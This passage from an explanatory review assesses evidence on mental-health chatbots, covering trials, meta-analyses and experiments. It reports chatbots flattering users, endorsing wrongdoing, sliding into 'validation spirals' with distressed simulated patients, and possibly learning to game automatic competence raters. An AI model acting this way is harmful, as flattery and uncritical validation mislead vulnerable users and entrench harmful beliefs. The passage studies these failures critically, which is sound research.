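Training against confrontation made the models more respectful but less persistent. In this study, persistence fell in all nine training runs, three for each model, to averages of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38. Attunement improved on only two of the three models. When the researchers lowered β from 0.5 to 0.05, which let the model move further from its starting point, persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73.

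Training the models against capitulation had almost no effect, but they capitulated so rarely that there was little to train on. There were only 20 pairs of replies for one model and 47 for another. The result therefore doesn't show that capitulation is hard to train out.

One exchange shows how the trained model became less persistent. A client says he doesn't drink fast and has only five or six beers over an evening. The untrained model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. The trained model, in a reply close to what Daniel hears every evening, calls the client's remark a good point and agrees that how he drinks matters, rather than the total.

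The change was usually smaller than that. On the scale from 0 to 3, the model's average persistence was 2.92 both before and after training, and the difference appeared only when the judge saw two replies side by side. Instructing the model to roll with resistance raised attunement more than any of the training did, without reliably reducing persistence. So a counsellor can respect a client and keep to the goal, as motivational interviewers have long claimed. But a company that trains its model not to sound preachy risks making it less persistent too.

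The models in this study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, which may behave differently. The study also covers only one style of counselling and a single reply at a time. Chen and colleagues note that a reply that looks like giving in may be a deliberate concession that a good counsellor returns to later.

The largest doubt is about the scores themselves. Three people with counselling training scored 96 of the replies, and their agreement on how to sort them into the four groups was only 0.11. The average kappa between pairs of coders was 0.42 for attunement but 0.13 for persistence. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to one coder, who gave pushy replies high persistence scores. But under the automatic judge's instructions, a reply that lectures the client can score 3 for persistence, so that coder's reading is not obviously wrong. The judge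 did better on direct comparisons, agreeing with the majority of coders on 76% of the clear decisions about persistence and 71% of those about attunement.

Raters can agree more closely than this. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had licensed counsellors rate 3,836 replies that human counsellors in China had typed to resisting clients. The raters had at least ten years' experience and used a detailed manual. Their kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.77 on four scales, including respect for autonomy and whether the reply gives the conversation a direction. The scales had only three levels, which may have made agreement easier. By these ratings, 41% of the replies gave the conversation no useful direction, so responding to resistance is difficult for human counsellors as well as for language models.

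### Too pushy or too agreeable

A difference in situations may explain why so many users complain of flattery even if these models rarely capitulate. Chen and colleagues told each model what the client had come to discuss, which gave it a goal to work toward, and the clients were resisting that goal. Daniel's chatbot has no such information, and he is looking for approval. Chen and colleagues also do not equate capitulation with sycophancy.

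*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) also found chatbots failing by being too agreeable. A language model played patients with depression, anxiety and other problems in conversations with three open-source mental health chatbots. At each turn, the simulated patient took one of six actions, such as expressing more distress, asking for approval or hinting at a crisis. A search program tried different sequences of these actions and further explored those that led the chatbot to make mistakes.

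The search found 67 failing conversations. The most common type, with 19 cases, was the "validation spiral", in which a chatbot keeps affirming someone's negative thoughts without offering another view or a way to cope. In one example, the user feels low at first and by the twelfth turn sees no point in continuing, while the chatbot treats each feeling as painful, understandable or valid. The same three chatbots had earlier offered suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time when researchers asked them directly about suicide. Scores for single replies can miss a validation spiral because the failure appears only across the conversation, and many of the replies would look kind and sensible to a coder who read them one at a time.

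The transcripts show that the chatbots went on validating the simulated patient as it sounded more and more distressed. The study can't show that validation deepens despair, because the simulated patient could express more distress whatever the chatbot had just written, and the researchers had programmed it to become less distressed after an empathic reply. The figure of 19 out of 67 also isn't an estimate of how often such spirals happen, because the program searched for failures.

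Simulated patients let researchers test dangerous situations without risk to anyone. For example, *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to assess a chatbot built on GPT-4o. But a simulated patient follows its instructions. In Baldo and colleagues' study, the patient had to send at least 40 messages, question every suggestion and refuse to let the session end early, whereas a real user might type "fine, I'll try" and close the app. A simulated patient also has no illness to recover from. Chandra and colleagues cite a study in which PHQ-9 scores worsened in 34% of simulated conversations, but those scores are a language model's estimates of how a person would answer.

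A single model might lecture a drinker and flatter Daniel, which would reconcile the two sets of results. These studies can't show whether this happens, because they tested different models with different kinds of client. A researcher could easily check by giving one model Daniel's remark about solitude twice, once with a note that he has come for help with seeing his friends and once without, and having coders compare the replies.

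### Scoring whole sessions

Clinicians can also give a session an overall score for competence. The usual instrument for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, also called the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has eleven items scored from 0 to 6. The items cover general skills, such as warmth and collaboration, and skills specific to CBT, such as identifying the client's key beliefs and helping the client test them. The usual threshold for competence is 40 out of 66.

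In an early comparison reported by Psychiatric News (2025), Acevedo and colleagues had a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each hold a 45-minute typed session with a person playing a patient. Of 75 mental health professionals and trainees who read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful and 16% rated ChatGPT that way. Each held only one session, so an unusually good or bad one could have decided the result, and ChatGPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

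Most studies since then had tested chatbots on short written scenarios instead of full sessions. For example, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, compared how general chatbots and licensed therapists replied to such scenarios. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, instead gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress a live session of CBT with a chatbot. According to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, one model talked to the participant for 30 minutes while a second tracked the time and the conversation and prompted the first to move on, from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, trying a technique and closing.

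Trained graduate students rated the transcripts, and 30 of the 65 sessions reached the threshold of 40. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1. Herbener and colleagues compared it with results from 18 earlier studies of human therapists, who averaged 40.3. The chatbot scored reliably lower when compared with all 18 studies (d = −0.30), but not when compared with only the six best-conducted ones (d = −0.08). Since the human scores came from different clients and raters, small differences are weak evidence that either the chatbot or the therapists did better.

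The scores on individual skills are more informative. The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration, but worse at identifying key beliefs, guiding people to their own discoveries and adapting techniques to the person. Such a chatbot would probably be good company for Daniel while he talked about the dinner, but it might not uncover his belief that people find him dull. Herbener told Dolan that a fuller assessment may need entirely new methods that account for tendencies peculiar to language models, such as sycophancy, because being able to challenge a client's beliefs is often considered important for change.

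These raters knew they were judging an AI. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which ratings of therapy transcripts depended heavily on whether people believed a human or an AI was speaking.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) avoided that problem. The study randomly assigned 227 people to a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, with a general model such as GPT-4 or Claude, or with the same model guided by the Limbic Layer, a program that adds clinical reasoning. Then 22 clinicians rated the anonymous transcripts.

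According to the company Limbic's own summary, experts rated models with the Limbic Layer above both the plain models and the human therapists on every aspect of competence. They scored 43% higher than the plain models on average, and the improvement was similar across the underlying models. This is the strongest evidence so far that a chatbot can conduct a CBT session to a high professional standard. It also suggests that the plain models' weaknesses come partly from a lack of direction rather than a lack of ability. The participants, however, gave the AI and the human therapists about the same scores.

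Limbic developed the layer and has an interest in the result. Ross Harper, one of the paper's authors, is the company's chief executive and co-founder, according to City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. Blind rating makes it hard for that interest to bias the scores, but the company still chose what to compare and which results to put first.

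### From a good session to a better life

A competence score depends on what the therapist says and the client types during the session. If Daniel's chatbot asked about the birthday at the right moment and he answered thoughtfully, clinicians would rate the session highly whether or not he went out on Friday. In motivational interviewing, Magill and colleagues found a very weak link from technique, through what clients say, to later behaviour.

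The same words may also affect a client differently when they come from a chatbot. Herbener asks whether a chatbot's warmth has the same effect on a client as a therapist's, and raters cannot answer that by reading the chatbot's messages.

Competence scores may become less informative as developers start to optimise for them. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues have built TherapyGym, a system that automatically scores chatbots' sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and is also used to improve the chatbots. A chatbot trained to raise its score may learn whatever the automatic rater rewards, including behaviour that doesn't help clients. Chen and colleagues' models became less persistent when training rewarded something else, and a similar decline in any quality that the scale omits could go unnoticed.

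Rollwage and colleagues measured outcomes beyond the session. They analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app, either on their own in North America or alongside human therapy in the English health service. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure.

A gap of 19 percentage points would be a large benefit if the layer had caused it, but nobody assigned people to more or less exposure. The layer operates mainly in structured therapy sessions rather than open chat, so the people with the highest exposure were largely those who did more structured therapy. They may have been more motivated or less unwell to begin with. In the study of online therapy for generalised anxiety, too, patients who finished the programme did far better than those who left early, although both groups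 were offered the same treatment. Some of the English patients' recovery presumably also came from their human therapists. Limbic could test its explanation by switching the layer off for a random half of users during structured sessions and comparing the two halves' recovery rates.

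## Randomised trials of symptom change

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to a chatbot group or a comparison group, so a difference between the groups shouldn't come from keener people choosing to use the chatbot, as it could among the users of Limbic's app. Researchers have run dozens of these trials, and on average depression scores improve more in the chatbot group. The meaning of that advantage depends on what the comparison group received.

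### What the other group gets

People on a waiting list answer the same questionnaires on the same dates as the chatbot users, and get the chatbot once the trial is over. This rules out natural recovery and regression to the mean as explanations for a difference between the groups. The difference could still have many other causes, because chatbot users also get reminders, exercises, time set aside to think about their problems, and a reason to expect they will feel better.

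Comparing a chatbot with a workbook that contains the same exercises narrows down why chatbot users improve. Both groups have something to do and some reason for hope, so if the chatbot users improve more, either the conversation helped or it got them to do more of the exercises. If the comparison group instead talks to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, both groups have conversations, so any advantage of the purpose-built chatbot probably comes from its therapeutic design.

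A trial comparing a chatbot with human therapy can help patients and health services judge whether the chatbot is as good as the treatment it might replace. It can't isolate the effect of any one ingredient, because the two treatments differ in so many ways. The trial also needs an untreated group. Without one, if chatbot users and therapy patients improve by the same amount, both treatments may have worked, or both groups may have recovered with time.

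### Therabot against a waiting list

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All of them had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. They gave 106 participants the chatbot Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four.

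The average changes in PHQ-9 score, as reported in The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial, were:

| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| After eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported that people with depression who used Therabot had a 51% average reduction in symptoms. That figure describes the change within the Therabot group, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. If the group's 7.93-point improvement is 51% of its starting score, it started at about 15.5. If people on the waiting list started at the same level, they improved by 27% without the chatbot, more than half the improvement in the Therabot group. The effect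 of Therabot is the remaining 3.71 points, or about 24% of the starting score.

A difference of 3.71 points is still worthwhile. It is about twice the change that moderately depressed patients in Kounali and colleagues' study needed before they said they felt better. Dividing the 3.71 points by the standard deviation of the changes (about 6 points) gives an effect size of 0.6.

The Mental Elf reports effect sizes for anxiety of 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For weight concerns, they were 0.82 and 0.63. These effects are large but very uncertain. For weight concerns after eight weeks, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 0.07 to 1.18, so the benefit could be negligible or very large.

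Jacobson said the results were comparable to gold-standard cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so he was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill. Dartmouth also reported that all participants who used Therabot improved markedly, which can be true only of the averages. If the changes followed a bell curve, a mean fall of 7.93 points with a standard deviation of 5.97 would mean that about 9% of the depressed users did not improve.

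According to a summary by C4TBH, a Dartmouth research centre, 95% of people with access to Therabot used it, for an average of 6.18 hours and 260 messages, on 24 different days. Their average score on the Working Alliance Inventory was 3.59, which the researchers considered similar to scores in outpatient therapy. It was also similar to the first-week scores of the scripted chatbots Woebot (3.36) and Wysa (3.64). The comparison is rough because different people rated each product, but it gives no sign that free conversation created a much stronger alliance than a script did.

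Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted the user if one was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave medical advice. If about 100 users sent 260 messages each and got one reply to each message, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. That rate is low for a trial, but at the same rate an app that sent ten million replies a day would need 5,000 corrections daily, and most apps have no staff checking replies.

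The trial therefore tested Therabot together with the team monitoring it. Heinz said that no generative system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The participants were also an unusual group, since they had answered an advertisement and about 60% had a university degree. Around a quarter were also having other treatment. Random assignment should have balanced these characteristics between the two groups, so they don't undermine the comparison, but the result may not apply to people who distrust AI or never see such advertisements.

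### A larger trial in Mexico

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, used the same kind of control group in a trial nine times as large. The three economists, who had no financial ties to the product, recruited 1,964 Mexican women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress. They gave half free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot trained in CBT techniques with a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments. The other half got access after six months.

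Over those six months, the app improved an overall measure of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that the share of women with at least moderate depression was 12.6 percentage points lower in the app group than in the control group, and the share with at least moderate anxiety was 8.7 points lower. So for every eight women who got the app, about one fewer had at least moderate depression.

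The researchers also asked about behaviour, and women with the app reported sleeping better, missing fewer days of work and going out more often. To measure going out, the researchers asked how many days in the past week a woman had gone out for reasons other than work or school. That question would suit Daniel much better than Van Swearingen and colleagues' question about leaving home, because his trips to the office wouldn't count. But it relies on the women's own reports, and they knew whether they had the app.

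In this trial the app made women about 5 percentage points more likely to see a therapist, mainly among those who were most distressed at the start. This goes against the worry that people will use such apps instead of therapy. Angelucci and colleagues calculate that the extra therapy explains only a small part of the improvement in mental health. How much the chatbot itself contributed is unclear, because the app also included a diary, audio exercises and self-assessments, which the control group did not have.

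### A workbook and a general chatbot

In 2024, Limbic's researchers compared the company's app, Limbic Care, with a PDF workbook containing the same CBT lessons and exercises. They recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The researchers randomly assigned 322 of them to the app and 218 to the workbook for six weeks. They paid both groups for filling in surveys but not for using the app or workbook.

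App users opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, while the other group opened the workbook 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes reading it. But depression scores fell by similar amounts, 2.97 points in the app group and 2.81 in the workbook group. Anxiety scores fell by 2.70 points in the app group and 3.46 in the workbook group, with no reliable difference after the researchers adjusted for the workbook group's higher starting scores. Sleep and daily functioning improved at about the same rate in both groups.

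This could mean that the app and the workbook were equally effective or that neither did much, and without an untreated group the trial can't show which. An average of 16 minutes' reading is very little treatment for six weeks, and people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.63 points in four weeks without treatment. Those were different people, probably with worse depression to begin with, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it makes it hard to treat the fall in the app group as evidence that the app worked.

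The researchers then looked at guided sessions, in which the app explores a user's problem and chooses exercises to suit it. About 30% of app users completed at least one, and those who did more improved more in anxiety and daily functioning. However, when the researchers compared people who had finished a guided session with people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook, the groups differed reliably only in functioning, not in anxiety or depression. People chose whether to do the sessions, so this comparison was no longer randomised.

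Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested whether their purpose-built product, ChatMind, does better than ChatGPT (*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*). ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, a short treatment in which people describe what they want to be different and look for a small step towards it. The researchers randomly assigned people who weren't having psychiatric treatment to one of three groups: nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks, nine conversations with ChatGPT, or nothing. The analysis included 147 people.

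Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the group that got nothing (effect sizes 0.47 and 0.44). Neither chatbot reliably improved anxiety, well-being or a measure of how much depression interfered with people's lives. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points on the PHQ-9, but the trial had so few people that the true difference could be anywhere from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's.

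So the trial gives no reason to think that ChatMind's design added anything, but it also doesn't show that ChatMind and its comparator are equally good. Missing answers make the result even less certain. According to the paper's text, 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, though one of its tables lists 66% of the ChatMind group as dropouts.

The result for ChatGPT is encouraging because most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one, but few use it as these participants did. The researchers told them to talk to it three times a week for at least ten minutes, as if to an AI therapist, about whatever was bothering them. Daniel, by contrast, reports his latest refusal every evening and waits to hear that he knows himself best. The trial cannot show what happens when people use ChatGPT without such instructions.

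### Group therapy and human feedback

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, reports the largest comparison of a chatbot with human therapy so far. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to twelve weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Kai works through ordinary messaging apps and, according to a press release on EurekAlert!, alerts a 24-hour human support team when it detects acute distress.

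Students who used Kai improved more on anxiety than those in group therapy. News reports led with this finding, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Because the trial had a waiting list, subtraction gives the effect of the group therapy itself:

| | Kai's advantage over waiting list | Kai's advantage over group therapy | Group therapy's advantage over waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7 points) | 2.15 | 2.17 | −0.02 |
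| Well-being (WHO-5 points) | 9.16 | 5.72 | 3.44 |

Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than being on the waiting list did, so Kai needed only to outperform the waiting list to outperform group therapy on anxiety. The therapy groups may have been badly suited to anxious students, or too few students may have attended. On depression, Kai's users improved by 1.99 points more than students on the waiting list, but about as much as those in group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the three groups.

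ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports a result that looks much larger. Among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of Kai's users dropped below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4% and 9.8% in the other two groups. An average difference of two points can produce a gap like this if many people start just above the threshold, because a small fall then takes them below it. The average also includes students who started with little anxiety and so had little room to improve. Shoshani is Kai.ai's chief psychologist, so an independent replication would be useful.

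Shoshani and colleagues also found that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai used it more (standardised coefficient 0.31) and improved more (0.58). If the second figure is read as a correlation, it is about twice the 0.278 that Flückiger and colleagues found in human therapy. But the Kai study's statistical model corrects for measurement error, and this correction makes links look stronger than in a simple correlation. The study also did not randomise the strength of the alliance, so the link may partly arise because recovering students came to feel a stronger alliance.

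The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, describes a second experiment that would compare Kai with individual therapy, which is a harder test.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial that divided 263 adults with social anxiety into six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online CBT course based on a self-help book. Four of those groups also received weekly written feedback on their homework, either from an AI model or from one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of the people receiving feedback the truth about who wrote it and misled the other half. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was put on a waiting list.

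This design can separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of who people believe wrote it. Neither the real author nor the stated one made a measurable difference to symptoms, side effects or how strong people felt the relationship was. If AI feedback worked only when people thought a human wrote it, those told that a human wrote their AI feedback should have done better than those who knew its source. On the Social Phobia Inventory, the scale that NHS England recommends for problems like Daniel's, average scores fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with human feedback.

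The result about beliefs is weaker than it looks, because many participants didn't believe what they were told, and a false label can't have much effect on someone who doubts it. When the researchers asked participants to guess whether a human or an AI was writing, most leaned towards AI, including many who had received human feedback. Only those who had a therapist and had been told so tended to think a human was writing, and even they were unsure.

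With roughly 44 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest advantage for the therapists. The researchers plan a larger trial to test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent. A licensed psychologist checked all the AI feedback before it was sent, though none needed changing. Most importantly, the AI only commented on homework. The course itself came from a book by people who know how to treat social anxiety, whereas Daniel's chatbot follows no course and sets no homework.

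### Use and benefit

Company usage records alone would have understated Mindsurf's benefit and overstated Limbic Care's. Of the Mexican women with access to Mindsurf, 82% used it in the first week, 36% were still active at two months, and fewer than 10% were active at six months. Even so, the women's mental health was still better than the control group's. People spent nearly four times as long with Limbic Care as with the workbook, but their symptoms improved no faster.

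Other results also suggest that people who use a chatbot more do not necessarily improve more. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, but depression fell by about the same amount in both groups. In Mexico, the women who improved most were not the ones who used the app most.

After three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomly chose which women in the app group would keep Mindsurf for three more months and which would lose it. The extra access raised use by 39% but brought no additional benefit. This is better evidence than any comparison of heavy and light users, because chance decided who could continue. But only 22% of the women were still active by then, so extending access made little difference to most of them. The experiment shows that the later months added little, but it does not rule out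 that use in the first weeks mattered.

The researchers' explanation is that women learned habits early on and kept them up. Women with the app more often reported practices it recommends, such as breathing exercises, regular sleep routines and setting boundaries with other people. In a mediation analysis, better sleep and healthier behaviour accounted for up to half of the gain in mental health. That figure is uncertain, since better mental health also helps people to sleep. But the explanation fits the timing, because someone who has learned to wind down before bed can keep doing it without nightly reminders from the app.

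If most of the benefit comes in the first few weeks, a company that charges a monthly subscription earns the most from users who stay after they have stopped benefiting, which gives it an incentive to keep them. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that such apps may need other sources of funding. A decline in active users can also reflect either disappointment or recovery, so researchers have to contact the people who left to find out which.

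### What the pooled results add

A meta-analysis combines many trials into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sohn and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations on depression, from 38 trials with 7,401 people, and 0.28 on anxiety, from 34 trials with 7,621 people. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, the effect on depression is about a point and a half. The average chatbot user ended up with less depression than about 62% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

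Of the 39 trials in the review, 31 tested an older technology, retrieval-based chatbots, which pick their replies from a stored set. The average effect in the eight trials of generative chatbots was not statistically significant, though this may be due to too little data. The review also did not find a reliable difference between the two kinds of chatbot.

The average also combines groups of users with different results. The effect on depression was 0.64 in trials of people with a diagnosed illness or another clinical condition, 0.34 in people with milder or less established problems, and 0.07 in the general population. Many people who confide in chatbots have no diagnosis, so the last figure may be the most relevant to them. The chatbots also had different purposes. Some treated depression, but one coached people with Parkinson's disease in smiling and speaking, and another helped people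 with diabetes manage their illness, which is less likely to relieve depression than a treatment designed for it.

Sohn and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the depression results, so trials with disappointing results may be missing from the literature. If so, the true average is probably below 0.31. They also report that 23 of the 39 trials gave no information from systematic safety monitoring, so those trials can't be used as evidence that the chatbots caused no harm.

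Sohn and colleagues cite three earlier reviews, which put the average effect on depression at 0.29, 0.64 and 0.82. The review with the highest figure also included voice-response systems, virtual assistants and tools that analyse the emotion in a text. The reviews covered different trials, and when trials vary this much, adding or removing a few can change the average a lot.

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025) pooled 14 trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their replies. The average effect was 0.30, almost the same as Sohn and colleagues found for chatbots of all kinds, but this estimate rests on much less evidence. Its confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.59, so the average effect could be close to zero. The paper reports 6,314 participants, but the samples listed for the 14 trials total only about 2,400, so the larger figure probably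 counts people again for each outcome.

The two reviews differ on which chatbots are generative. Zhang classifies XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot for depression, as generative, while Sohn and colleagues classify it as retrieval-based. Zhang also included Limbic's workbook trial, which is absent from the other review. Zhang counted any distress as an outcome, including anxiety before surgery or about speaking English in class. Some of these chatbots were designed to explain an anaesthetic or provide conversation practice, not to treat a mental illness.

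This variety shows up in the prediction interval, which Zhang gives as −0.85 to 1.67. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average of all trials. A prediction interval describes how far the true effect in a new trial of a similar kind might be from that average. In simplified form:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(variance of true effects + squared standard error of the average)

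Here t is a multiplier of about 2 that widens the interval to cover 95% of cases. More trials narrow the confidence interval by shrinking the standard error, but they don't shrink the variance of true effects, because that reflects real differences between chatbots, users and comparison groups.

On the PHQ-9, again with a standard deviation of 5, Zhang's interval runs from about 4 points worse than the comparison group to 8 points better. The published numbers aren't quite consistent, since the middle of the interval is 0.41 standard deviations, not 0.30. Recalculating the interval from the variances in the paper gives roughly −1.0 to 1.6, which leads to the same conclusion. If true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten new trials would have a true effect below zero.

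An effect below zero means that the comparison group did better, and in some trials that group got real help. One trial in the review, for example, compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline. It therefore doesn't follow that three in ten chatbots make people worse. The interval also doesn't describe individuals, some of whom may get worse even in a trial with a good average. It does mean that the figure of 0.30 can't be used to predict how well any particular chatbot will work.

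Zhang also found that chatbots offering company or emotional support had a larger effect (0.77) than those built for a specific task, such as giving information or leading an exercise (0.007). The first figure was not statistically significant on its own, so it is weak evidence that Daniel's chatbot has the right approach. In one of the trials of company, people rated their feelings after a 20-minute conversation with the companion chatbot Replika, which measures the kind of short-term improvement that Daniel already gets every evening.

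Neither review includes the 2026 trials of Kai, ChatMind and Mindsurf or the Stockholm trial, which came out after their searches ended. Their averages therefore leave out most of the direct comparisons with ChatGPT and human help. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier reviews for mixing comparison groups and sets out to separate them in trials with university students. The choice of comparison group matters a good deal in the newer trials. ChatMind reduced depression by 2.67 points more than no treatment and by 0.19 points more than ChatGPT, so a review could report either a moderate effect or almost none from the same 44 people.

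## Experiments on what users believe and do afterwards

Other experiments measure the kinds of outcomes that a fall in a depression score can't show, such as whether Daniel has grown surer that he prefers solitude, or has apologised to the friend whose dinner he missed. In most of them, researchers randomly vary what the chatbot says, for example whether it agrees with the user, and then ask what the user believes, plans to do or has done.

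### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages. Another model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated what share of those with a clear position approved of the user's action.

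| Messages | Approval by people | Average approval by the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 ordinary requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher |
| 2,000 posts about disputes in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document | No comparison | 47% |

Overall, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the second row reports a rate 51% higher than zero, which is impossible in relative terms. If so, the models approved in about 87% of their replies to ordinary requests for advice. The human rate in the second row is zero because the researchers chose posts that the Reddit forum had condemned.

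The Decoder quotes one of these posts, in which someone asks whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

A simple check for false statements would miss much of this. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it has both contradicted and flattered the user. Daniel's chatbot does something similar when it tells him he knows himself best.

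### Real conflicts, discussed with two kinds of chatbot

In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that endorsed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it. The endorsing model approved about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

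Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than the other group did. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read one reply. The differences were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points on being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points on making amends. People may find it easier to change their minds about a quarrel that isn't theirs.

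The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one. Writing an apology is closer to an act than choosing a number on a scale, but it is still easier than delivering the apology.

These effects did not depend on whether the reply had a warm tone or whether it was labelled as written by an AI or a person. People trusted replies labelled as AI-written less, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much. Reminding Daniel that he is talking to software would therefore probably not protect him. A more promising explanation for the effects is that agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

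The experiments compare an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, with no neutral version, so a difference between the groups could mean that agreement made people more stubborn or that criticism made them more contrite. The researchers left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built one for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by having a second model delete approving language from the first model's replies. Their 1,099 participants discussed a conflict with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. After a single conversation, the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they blamed the other person or how well they took that person's perspective.

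The two results use different measures, so both can be right. But together they suggest that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot changing people's minds. A later result from Ibrahim and colleagues is consistent with this. Users of an agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but no more certain than users of a neutral one.

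Also, nobody independent judged who was right in the real conflicts. Some of the 800 people may have been in the right, in which case their greater confidence was justified. The imagined disputes are better evidence that agreement can mislead, because a large group of strangers had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

### Why good ratings can reward bad advice

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with a similar question. Many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", although it had only repeated their own side of the story.

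If a company uses the kind of training that Chen and colleagues used and lets users pick the better replies, the model will tend to become more agreeable. A company could make the same mistake without any training, by giving two versions of a chatbot to different users and keeping the one with higher ratings and more return visits. In the imagined disputes, this method would have picked the version that sided with people who had behaved badly, and the company could not have detected the problem from the ratings.

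Giving users a choice of styles may not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without saying which was which, and then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeable one was the most popular, with 54.6% choosing it. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging one more often called its advice objective. Nearly half of the participants therefore preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot, and a company that kept only the agreeable one would serve them poorly.

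### Three weeks of agreement

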